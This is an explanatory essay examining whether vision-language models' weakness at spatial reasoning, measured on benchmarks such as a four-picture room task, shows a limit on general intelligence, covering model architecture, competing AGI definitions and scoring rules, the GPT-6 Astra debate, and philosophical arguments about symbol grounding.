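# Does the spatial reasoning gap between vision-language models and humans show a limit on general intelligence?

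## What the argument claims and what would count as a limit

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images or video together with text and answer in text. Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, how they are turned, how far apart they are, and how this changes with movement or viewpoint. People do far better than the models on many spatial reasoning tests. Some researchers take this gap as a sign that such models, as currently built, cannot reach general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to do the range of tasks a capable adult can do. Other definitions of general intelligence exist, and the choice between them matters.

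*Same Space or Not* by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tests spatial reasoning with four pictures of a room, each taken from a different camera position. Three show the same scene, and one shows it after an object has moved, turned or vanished. The person or model has to pick the one that doesn't fit. In one example, a basketball appears in pictures B and D but not in A or C. Picture C doesn't include the spot where the ball should be, but picture A shows that spot empty, so A is the answer. Each picture looks normal by itself, so the only way to find the answer is to work out from the other views what each camera should see. People chose correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro.

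### How an image becomes an answer

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the most common design as a chain of functions. For an image $x$ and a question $\sigma$:

$$VLM(x,\sigma) = LM(FLAT(CONN(\psi(x)), \phi(\sigma)))$$

The chain runs from the inside out. The image arrives as a grid of small square patches. A vision encoder, $\psi$, turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A connecting layer, $CONN$, converts these vectors to the length the language model works with, and often merges neighbours so that fewer remain. $FLAT$ lays the grid out in a single row and joins it to the vectors for the words of the question, $\phi(\sigma)$. The language model, $LM$, then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Image patches have become tokens too: in the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination*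 (2026), they enter the language model "like the embedding of any other token". (Some models, Llama 3.2 among them, feed the image in through a separate attention mechanism.)

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, which are then averaged into 256 tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. Qwen3-VL merges fewer patches, four per token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

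Spatial layout could be lost at any of these steps, beginning with the encoder. Many encoders are trained to match pictures to captions, which rewards encoding what a picture contains more than where things are in it. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) searched each layer of several encoders for information about how an object is rotated. This information was strongest in the middle layers and had often faded by the last. Qwen3-VL passes on features from several encoder layers, which may recover some of this information.

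Li and colleagues checked which images count as most similar to a given image before and after the connecting layer converts the encoder's output. About half of these nearest neighbours changed in two of their three models, and nearly 90% changed in the third, Qwen2.5-VL. But Qwen2.5-VL's converted vectors worked better than the originals in a search for pictures of the same bird species, with recall among the first five results rising from 11.7% to 26.4%. So a connector can rearrange most of the encoder's output without doing harm.

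The model then flattens the grid of image patches into a single row. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, argue that this discards the two-dimensional structure that spatial reasoning needs. An obvious fix is to give each token a position code for its row and column. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that using such codes among image tokens helps a model find the exact region a phrase describes. But when Alam and colleagues added them to LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 57.2% on one spatial test and fell from 49.0% to 44.3% on another.

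An earlier experiment on LLaVA 1.5 is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the image tokens before passing them to the language model, and accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.74 points. The model may have ignored layout, or the benchmarks may hardly have required it, an explanation Qi and colleagues allow for a companion experiment. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that the encoder in newer models stores the arrangement of objects in vectors all over the image, including the background. If LLaVA's encoder does the same, shuffling the tokens would leave much of that information intact.

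The language model's reasoning can also go wrong as it writes. *SpatialImaginer* (2026) argues that when a model reasons about complicated rearrangements only in words, its reasoning often stops matching any possible layout. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) separated finding the objects from reasoning about them, and found that the reasoning was the main bottleneck. Finally, the model has to give its answer as a sentence, a coordinate or an option letter. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) treats this as a separate mismatch, since some spatial answers are easier to draw than to state.

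### The skills involved

"Spatial reasoning" covers several skills, and a model may have some without the others. The simplest is judging relative position, such as whether a mug is to the left of a kettle. Judging distance and size is closer to measurement, as when someone judges whether a sofa will go through a door. Mental rotation means judging how an object would look after being turned, which people do when they work out how a suitcase will fit in a car boot. In the classic laboratory version, which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971, people see two drawings of unfamiliar block figures and decide whether they show one object from two angles or an object and its mirror image.

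Perspective taking means judging how a scene looks from a position other than the viewer's own. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking what a person would have on their right if they were sitting on the sofa. The remaining skill is building a map from partial views. A visitor who has walked through a flat can often tell that the bathroom is behind the kitchen wall, even without having seen both at once. Cognitive scientists have long studied this kind of large-scale mapping separately from reasoning about the shapes of small objects, and *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) bases its benchmark on that division.

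The four-picture task combines these skills. A solver has to match objects across viewpoints, track how each is turned, and understand the four pictures as views of a single room.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The case against vision-language models usually starts from how they represent the world. In a survey of the field, Liu and colleagues contrast the continuous geometry of physical space with the discrete tokens of a language model. They argue that such a model learns "left of" as a pattern of words that occur together, and has no internal map that it could rotate or adjust. *From Perception to Action* (2026), which considers artificial general intelligence, similarly argues that models can associate images with text but have "no internal model of 3D structure". However, the contrast with discrete tokens fits text better than images, because an image token is a vector of continuous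 values. Experiments are needed to determine whether such vectors preserve geometry.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. General intelligence, or understanding of the world, requires structured spatial cognition.
2. Vision-language models fall well short of people on spatial tests.
3. The shortfall shows a missing ability and not a fault of the tests.
4. Further training of the same kind will not supply that ability.

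The argument's conclusion is that no amount of further training will make the present kind of vision-language model understand the world or become generally intelligent.

"Structured" here describes a record of the scene that the model's answers depend on, with parts the model can recombine. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) looks for such "structured, compositional representations that play a functional role in behavior". Getting spatial questions right isn't enough to show that a model has them, because a model that had memorised many facts about kitchens could say where the kettle probably stands without any such representation.

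The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. If any premise fails, this argument no longer supports the conclusion, though it may still be true. The premises require different kinds of evidence. What general intelligence requires depends on what one means by the term, so no test score can settle it, and "understanding" may require more or less than "intelligence" does. The claim that models score below people can be checked by measurement, and a new model can overturn it for any given test, while the claim about further training is a forecast.

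Inferring a missing ability from low scores is the step that writers most easily take without noticing. For example, *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025) lists failures on mental rotation, perspective taking and mechanical reasoning and says that they indicate "a lack of structured spatial representations". They might, but a model could also fail because it misread the question or never used information that it had.

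### What a score can show

Linguists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Tests measure performance, so they can miss competence. Cui and colleagues give a clear example. They amplified the encoder's own signal about layout inside the models, which added no new information about the pictures, and up to 55% of previously wrong answers on a set of everyday photographs became right.

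Performance can also overstate ability. On the four-picture task, human graders rejected the explanations for 29.5% of the models' correct choices as insufficient or false. Some correct answers come from a shortcut, a method that doesn't use the ability the test is meant to measure.

A score has to be compared with both the chance level, which is the score random guessing would earn, and the human baseline, which is the score of a sample of people on the same test. In *A benchmark dataset for perceiving object spatial relationships*, people had to pick which of two images showed the same spatial relationship as a sample image, and they were right 97% of the time. The best of the image models tested, which were vision systems without a language model, reached 67.5%. Since guessing earns 50%, that model covered only a little over a third of the distance between chance and the human baseline.

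Models can also score below chance. On the four-picture task, where chance is 25%, five of the six models did so because some unchanged pictures look more suspicious than the altered one. Unlike a score at chance, a score below chance means that the model favors particular wrong answers.

Human baselines deserve the same scrutiny. The 83.3% on the four-picture task comes from ten adults the researchers recruited through their personal networks, and one person answered each question. That is a reasonable estimate of what attentive adults can do, but not of how people in general perform. *SpinBench* (Zhang et al., 2026), which tests rotation and perspective taking, reports 91.2% accuracy for people. It also reports a strong correlation between how long people took on a task and how accurately models did it, so models and people shared at least some difficulties.

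### Three strengths of "limit"

People who say that spatial reasoning is a limit of these models can mean three things of very different strength.

The mildest claim is that today's models do badly at spatial reasoning. Supporting it requires a sound test, current models and a fair human baseline. The claim should also name a skill and a date, because it will stop being true if models improve enough. *OmniSpatial* (2025) noted that leading models of mid-2025 had passed 90% on two tests of basic spatial relations but still struggled with harder tasks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made a claim of this strength in 2025, when they opened their paper by answering the question in its title with "Not yet".

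A stronger claim is that the weakness persists despite training. One low score cannot support this claim. A series of results would have to show that performance stays flat as models grow and training examples accumulate, or that gains disappear when the task changes slightly. The examples must also contain what a learner would need; otherwise, the failure is due to the data. Cao and colleagues trained a small open model on 700 four-picture questions and raised its accuracy on new rooms from 22% to 42%, which is far below human accuracy but little evidence that the weakness resists training. The premise that further training will not help requires at least this stronger claim.

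The strongest claim is that no amount of training would help, because the architecture cannot represent what the task requires. Establishing this takes a proof about the system actually in use. CLIP, a widely used system for matching images with captions, compresses a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another, then compares their directions. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that no such scheme can represent both basic image content and spatial relations correctly. They avoid this limit by keeping a separate vector for each image patch and comparing each one with each word. The vision-language models described above also keep separate patch vectors, so the theorem does not apply to them.

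Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, aim closer to the target. They ask that an encoder $E$ mirror the structure of rotation itself. For every rotation $g$ and image $I$,

$$E(g \cdot I) = \rho(g)E(I)$$

where $\rho(g)$ is a matrix that does to the vector what $g$ does to the object. Rotations in three dimensions do not commute (tipping a book forward and then turning it gives a different result from turning it first), and they contain a finite set of rotations that mathematicians call non-solvable. By a theorem of David Barrington's, multiplying out a long sequence drawn from such a set is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits get deeper as the input grows. A vision transformer, the usual kind of encoder, has a fixed number of layers, which places it in the class TC⁰. On the standard conjecture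 that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, Lyu and colleagues conclude that no such encoder can meet the condition in a single pass.

The argument is weakest where it moves from sequences to pictures, because the difficulty of multiplying a sequence of rotations need not carry over to recognizing the result. The encoder receives a single picture of the object after all the rotations, rather than the sequence itself, and that picture is no larger after twenty rotations than after one. The finite set of rotations has only 60 members, so a table of 60 views would be enough for a given object, and a fixed-depth network can store such a table.

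Lyu and colleagues trained linear maps to predict how an encoder's vectors change after one step of a rotation or shift, then chained up to twenty of these predictions. Errors grew much faster for 3D rotations than for shifts across the image, so these encoders do not represent rotation in a form that linear maps can predict well. They could still represent orientation in a less convenient form, and Mason and colleagues found evidence of this. A small classifier working from frozen encoders could often tell a rotated object from its mirror image, although with unrestricted rotations of block figures, only the largest version of one encoder gave it enough information to do so.

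Even a sound theorem about a single pass would not establish what a model can do when it reasons in many written steps. Lyu and colleagues grant that such steps lift the bound in theory, but argue that small errors would compound. That argument is about reliability in practice, so it supports the claim that the weakness is hard to train away, but it doesn't show that overcoming it is impossible.

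## Whether general intelligence includes spatial ability

The argument from the spatial gap assumes that general intelligence requires structured spatial cognition. This could mean that spatial ability is part of the definition of general intelligence, as the javelin is part of the decathlon. In that case, that assumption depends on which definition is used, and no experiment could refute it. It could also mean that other abilities depend on spatial ability. Systems with poor spatial ability should then do badly at other tasks too, which can be tested.

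### What each definition asks for

Researchers disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts existing definitions by what each one counts as an achievement. Whether a system that is good at everything except spatial tasks counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition.

The definition hardest for such a system to meet comes from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as memory and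 visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. The paper adapts the theory into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system counts as AGI when it scores 100. Visual processing is one of the ten domains and includes mental rotation. This definition makes spatial ability part of general intelligence by stipulation, so a system that lacks it is not AGI, however strong its other abilities are.

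Under that stipulation, a person blind from birth would lose all ten visual points, yet nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. Blind people find their way around a house by touch, sound and movement, so the example is a reason to stop treating spatial ability as a kind of seeing, not a reason to exclude it from general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors, so their battery has few ways to credit spatial ability that doesn't depend on pictures.

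François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, not how well it scores. By this definition, what matters is how much practice the system would need to learn a spatial skill, compared with a person, and a low score alone does not show a lack of intelligence. The small open model that Cao and colleagues trained on the four-picture task was still far below people after hundreds of practice questions. For Chollet, that slow improvement would be stronger evidence against the model's intelligence than its low starting score. Aguilera Briones notes the objection that a puzzle benchmark may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Its defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and people find them easy, so failing them reveals a real gap.

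Under OpenAI's founding charter, a system is generally intelligent if it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A spatially weak system could pass this test if enough of that work makes few spatial demands. Whether it would pass depends on which jobs one counts. Plumbing and surgery seem to require a sense of space, but in desk work a system can often use design software to compute a rotation exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues object that earning power is the wrong measure, since the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being intelligent. Aguilera Briones adds that a machine can replace a worker simply because it costs less.

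Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades how well a system performs and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it covers, so a system with a spatial weakness would be given a level rather than a pass or fail. The loosest definition in common use requires only that a system beat people at many cognitive tasks. Whoever claims that a system meets this definition also picks the tasks, and can leave out the spatial ones.

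Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge, under each definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under the loose performance definition. It did not hold under the psychometric, skill-acquisition and levels approaches, and it could not be judged under the economic one without data on how much labor the systems had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did the grading, so the details are open to challenge. Even so, the comparison shows that people who agree on every test result can disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent. Someone who uses the spatial gap to deny that a model is AGI therefore has to specify which definition they are using.

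### How much one weakness costs

Even within the ten-domain definition, how much a spatial weakness lowers the score depends on how the points are allocated. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten visual points into four for perception, three for generating images and video, two for visual reasoning and one for spatial scanning. Visual reasoning covers mental rotation, mental folding (working out which flat net will not fold into a cube), some questions about physical action, and chart reading. Spatial scanning means exploring a complicated picture quickly and accurately, as in solving a maze. Other domains also contain a few spatial items. Working memory includes questions about where the refrigerator is for someone facing the kitchen window, and mathematics includes geometry.

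GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the definition appeared in October 2025, scored two points for perception, two for generation, and zero for visual reasoning and spatial scanning. It scored full marks for geometry in the same battery. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but these results are still a useful example of how a weakness affects an average.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, converts the four visual scores to percentages: 50, 67, 0 and 0. Weighting them by the points available gives an ordinary average of

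$$0.4 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 67 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0 = 40.1$$

so GPT-5 appears to have about two fifths of a person's visual ability. A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. To keep the calculation from collapsing, Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$100 \times 0.5^{0.4} \times 0.67^{0.3} \times (10^{-6})^{0.2} \times (10^{-6})^{0.1} \approx 1.1$$

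Without the weights, the result is 0.1. The same four scores now describe a system with almost no visual ability.

The floor largely determines both of those small numbers, so neither means much in itself. With a floor of 1% instead of one millionth, the weighted geometric mean would be 16.9 and the unweighted one 7.6. Hendrycks and colleagues also report the visual sub-scores in whole points, so a zero may mean no ability or some ability that earned no point. That difference hardly affects an ordinary average, but a geometric mean magnifies it.

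Fourati treats both averages as members of one family. For $n$ scores $s_i$ and an exponent $p$,

$$AGI_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average and $p = -1$ the harmonic mean, while the formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. The lower $p$ goes, the less a strength can make up for a weakness, until only the lowest score counts. Across all ten domains GPT-5 scores 58 at $p = 1$ (Hendrycks and colleagues print 57), 16 at $p = 0$, and 0 at $p = -1$. Fourati proposes averaging over the whole range from −1 to 1, which gives 24, and finds support in GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. That is thin support. A percentage on one puzzle set and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and GPT-5 also had benchmark scores much closer to 58.

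GPT-5 scored zero in only one domain, long-term memory storage, so spatial weakness isn't what lowers its total here either. A hypothetical system with full marks everywhere except for zeros in visual reasoning and spatial scanning would show how much a purely spatial weakness lowers the total.

| How the scores are combined | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average within each domain and across the ten domains | 97 |
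| Ordinary average within each domain, geometric mean across the ten | 96.5 |
| Weighted geometric mean within each domain, geometric mean across the ten, with Fourati's floor | 66 |
| Lowest sub-score only | 0 |

The level at which a stricter average is applied matters as much as the choice of average. In the second row, switching to a stricter average across domains surprisingly lowers the system's score by only half a point, because the calculation uses the visual domain's overall score of 70, not the individual zeros within that domain.

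If the definition is taken literally, any spatial weakness keeps a system from being AGI whichever average is used, because each average reaches 100 only when every score does. The choice of average matters only if the pass mark is below 100. It probably has to be lower for ordinary adults to pass, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents mastery across all the tested abilities, which is more than a college degree implies. With a pass mark of 95, the imaginary system counts as generally intelligent under the first two rows of the table but not under the last two.

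Fourati defends strict averages by arguing that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest holds back the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst component, and warn that a system scoring 90 overall with no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The argument is persuasive for memory, because a system that cannot retain yesterday's work is hampered in almost any long job. It doesn't automatically extend to mental rotation, where the penalty for a poor score should depend on how much else relies on that ability. The choice of averaging rule therefore rests on an empirical claim about what spatial ability supports.

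### Whether spatial ability rises and falls with other abilities

In people, general intelligence includes spatial ability. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, including spatial ability, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. This pattern is the main reason for speaking of general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that other abilities depend on spatial ability, because two abilities can be correlated when both benefit from something else, such as good attention or good schooling. Even if the correlation between two abilities were 0.5, differences in one would account for only a quarter of the variance in the other, and many people would be good at one and mediocre at the other.

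There is much less evidence for models. *Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 vision-language models on 312 questions from nine tests that psychologists had designed to measure five abilities in people. For spatial orientation, the model follows a dashed path through a map of an imaginary city and states whether the path goes left or right at each of 32 turns. In one of the two mental rotation tests, the model sees a figure made of cubes and chooses which two of four drawings show the same figure turned. Models got credit for each correct option they chose, but none if they also chose a wrong one. Xu and colleagues took the human scores from earlier studies.

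The models averaged 24.95 out of 100, while people averaged 68.38. The best model reached 31.22, and some scored below chance on certain abilities. The same abilities were hard for models and people, with the highest average for spatial orientation and the lowest for mental rotation. All the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 or before, so the size of the gap is out of date.

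Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model that was good at one of the five abilities tended to be good at the others. Every correlation was below 0.4. They conclude that the abilities are independent in models, and take this as confirmation that each one is basic.

Thirteen models are too few to support that conclusion. If each model counts once, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. The scores were also bunched near the bottom of the scale, which tends to hide any correlation. Overall results ranged only from 16 to 31, and three models failed the orientation test completely. Still, the finding would matter if a larger study confirmed it. Psychologists group spatial skills into one broad ability because people who are good at one tend to be good at the rest. If models don't show the same pattern,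 then a model's "spatial ability" is an average of unrelated skills, and failing at mental rotation would be little evidence of whether it can follow a map.

Xu and colleagues compared spatial abilities only with each other, so none of this shows whether spatial ability correlates with mathematical or language ability. Factor analysis of model scores could help answer that question, and researchers have begun to use the method. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that the capabilities of a range of AI systems are highly correlated with the computing power used to pre-train them. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether the links among language models' capabilities are "indications of artificial general intelligence or achievement".

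Such correlations are hard to interpret because models trained with more compute are usually better at most things. Suppose that mathematics scores and spatial scores each had a correlation of 0.8 with training compute, and that nothing else connected them. They would still correlate with each other at 0.64, and a factor analysis would produce what looked like a general ability. Researchers would have to compare models trained with similar amounts of compute before they could conclude that one ability supports another.

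The opposite finding is easier to interpret. If advanced mathematics required good spatial ability, no model could excel at mathematics while being poor at spatial reasoning, so one clear exception would refute the claim.

### Excellent mathematics with poor spatial reasoning

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes close to being that exception. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83%. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Yet Astra Pro, the version for higher-paying users, scored less than half as high as people on the four-picture task.

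So a system doesn't need to match people at spatial reasoning from images to do research mathematics. This matters because the two abilities are plausibly linked in people, many of whom think about mathematics in pictures. A tester can reasonably expect a gifted mathematician to solve a simple puzzle about a turned chair, but can't assume the same of a model that does research mathematics, so the model's spatial ability has to be measured directly.

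Astra Pro scored above chance on the four-picture task, so it may have some of the ability. The result also doesn't rule out the weaker premise that advanced mathematics needs *some* grasp of space, or the possibility that some branches need more of it than others. The spacing of prime numbers is a question about a line, so success there is poor evidence about subjects whose objects are hard to describe except by their shape.

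Astra reportedly does well on some spatial tasks as well as on mathematics. OpenAI reports 95.9% on BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, lists a printed circuit board, a 3D city and an animated car transmission among the things OpenAI says the model can build in specialized software. Astra may do better on these tasks than on the four-picture task because design software stores positions and angles as numbers, which a model that is good at mathematics can calculate with, whereas the four-picture task requires it to work out the arrangement of a room from photographs. If so, its weakness is more in getting spatial information out of images than in reasoning about space. BenchCAD and the four-picture task differ in many other ways, so comparing them can only suggest this explanation.

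The only dependency on visual reasoning that Hendrycks and colleagues name is in digital work. They wrote in 2025 that deficits in visual reasoning limit how well AI agents can work in complex digital environments. By OpenAI's figures, Astra finds the right spot on a crowded professional screen 92.7% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro and scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of whole computer tasks. Weak visual reasoning may cause some of its remaining errors, but it has not kept the model from being useful for such work. Other activities, most obviously physical work, might depend more heavily on spatial ability.

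The claim that other abilities depend on spatial ability therefore looks doubtful, at least for mathematics and much computer work. This doesn't affect the claim that spatial ability is itself part of general intelligence. If general intelligence means the full range of a capable adult's abilities, a system without spatial ability lacks part of that range, whatever it achieves with prime numbers.

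### The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The release of Astra started a public dispute over these definitions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. This is a prediction about how people will use the term, and it doesn't commit him to any test, spatial or otherwise, that Astra could fail.

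Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's claims, answered the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), calling the model a genuine advance. He is especially pleased by reports that it writes down compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar game environments, since he has argued for years that AI needs such models of the world. One of these descriptions, which he quotes from the ARC Prize organization, records which way a part is facing and how long several mechanisms are, so it is a kind of spatial representation. But he argues that success on the ARC-AGI puzzles is not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task", and that nobody yet knows how robust the new capability is. He expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He calls the whole assessment very tentative.

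His objection continues one he made before Astra existed, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. There, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they regard as the historical core of the idea. Astra's profile gives this some support, because FrontierMath problems have checkable answers and a developer can train heavily on such problems. But many spatial questions, including the four-picture ones, have checkable answers too, so Marcus's division between verifiable and open-ended tasks doesn't explain why a model should master the maths problems and struggle with the spatial questions.

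Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the analyst firm Forrester, agrees that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it also criticizes Marcus for not using the ten-domain definition, which he wrote with 32 co-authors. He instead pointed to a list of ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. Forrester considers several of those tasks closer to superintelligence than to general intelligence.

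The charge is fair on consistency, but returning to the earlier definition would not obviously help Huang. When Hendrycks and colleagues published it, they thought a score of 100 unlikely within a year, and their battery tests the kind of spatial skill that the four-picture task suggests Astra still does poorly on. If its trouble with turned and missing objects carries over to the battery's rotation and folding items, it would lose up to two of the 100 points. Under a strict reading, Astra would then not count as generally intelligent, though almost anyone using the term informally would find a two-point shortfall a strange reason to exclude it.

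## Whether understanding needs a grounding in space

GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics count against the view that good reasoning depends on spatial ability. They count less strongly against the view that a system without a structured grasp of space doesn't understand its own words, however good its answers are. On that view, Astra's work on prime numbers is a skilful arrangement of symbols. This is a stronger form of the first premise, and test scores can't easily refute it because it concerns understanding rather than the quality of the answers. It needs other support, which its defenders look for in philosophy, psychology and brain research.

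### Space as the scaffolding of thought

The best-known statement of the view is Fei-Fei Li's essay *From Words to Worlds*, published in November 2025. Li is the Stanford computer scientist who built ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped start modern deep learning. Her essay calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and "knowledgeable but ungrounded". Grounded words are connected to the things they stand for, not only to other words.

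Li begins with evolution, noting that animals sensed the world and moved through it long before any of them spoke. Many scientists suspect that this loop of perceiving and acting drove the evolution of intelligence. Children also learn by playing with things for months before they talk. Adults use spatial skill without noticing when they park a car or pour coffee while half asleep, and firefighters in a collapsing building rely on gestures and instincts that words could not replace. She concludes that spatial intelligence is "the scaffolding upon which our cognition is built", and that it drives reasoning about even the most abstract topics.

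She adds examples from history. Eratosthenes worked out the Earth's circumference from a shadow in Alexandria, and Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by moving metal plates and wire around until the pieces fitted. She writes that text alone can't capture this kind of thinking.

Her remedy is a "world model", a system that can generate scenes with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, and predict how a scene will change after an action. She thinks present models make simple spatial tasks, such as counting the different chairs in a short video, needlessly hard by cutting everything into one- or two-dimensional sequences of tokens. Li co-founded World Labs, which builds world models, and the essay promotes its first product, Marble. She has pursued visual intelligence for her whole career, so she may well have founded the company because of this belief, but she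 does have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The historical examples support a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. Each discovery was about something spatial (the size of a planet, the shape of a molecule), so they show that spatial reasoning helps with spatial problems. Eratosthenes' reasoning can also be expressed quite well in text. The sun's rays arrive parallel, so the angle of the shadow in Alexandria equals the angle at the Earth's centre between Alexandria and Syene, where the sun cast no shadow. That angle was about a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between the two cities.

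"Scaffolding" is also ambiguous. Builders take scaffolding down once a building can stand, and human minds may likewise have needed spatial experience to develop without still needing it to think about contract law. The route evolution took also doesn't have to be the only one.

Part of her argument doesn't depend on any of this. A system that can't represent space can't drive a car or guide a robot through a hospital. World models might be the right way to build robots even if language models already understand a great deal.

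### Symbols defined by other symbols

The word "ungrounded" goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad adds in a footnote that the task would be just as impossible with the entire body of Chinese literature to hand. Learning from that much text and nothing else is close to how developers train a text-only language model.

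In his solution, a mind first forms "iconic" representations, which are analog copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These are enough to tell two horses apart, but not to recognise something as a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. So the mind also learns a detector for the features that horses share and other animals lack, and attaches the name "horse" to it. Once "horse" and "stripes" have such detectors, "zebra" can be defined in words as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one.

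This argument applies much more strongly to text-only models than to vision-language models. An image encoder that has learned to match pictures with captions is roughly the kind of feature detector that Harnad asks for, and he suggested using neural networks to build one. The grounding he describes is also sensory, not specifically spatial. It works word by word, so a system could ground "horse" well and "behind" poorly. Failures on spatial tests would then cast doubt on the model's grasp of spatial words, but not of the rest of its vocabulary.

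Harnad's criterion for success gives the spatial gap some weight, because it requires a grounded system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe all the objects and states of affairs that its symbols refer to. A ball being behind a box is one such state of affairs, so a model that talks about balls behind boxes but can't pick them out in photographs fails part of the test. But Harnad says that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind. Engineers would have no reason to demand it if a machine did everything they wanted without it, although he expected grounding to improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

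### What humans do and what any mind must do

A more ambitious theory from psychology is grounded cognition, which is mainly associated with Lawrence Barsalou. It holds that thinking of a hammer partly means re-creating the experience of seeing, gripping and swinging one. If all concepts work like this, even abstract ones such as "justice" and "seven" depend on perception and action.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) finds this position too strong even for people. Some concepts, such as "red", plausibly contain something sensory, but he reports that the evidence for abstract subjects such as mathematics favours concepts that aren't tied to any sense. He also notes that Barsalou himself allows that an AI system might have concepts of that kind.

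Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, distinguishes the claim that human thinking requires having had senses from the claim that all possible thinking does. Only the general claim applies to machines, but nearly all the evidence concerns the claim about humans. He points out that Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the claim about humans and rejected the general one, since they believed that angels think without senses.

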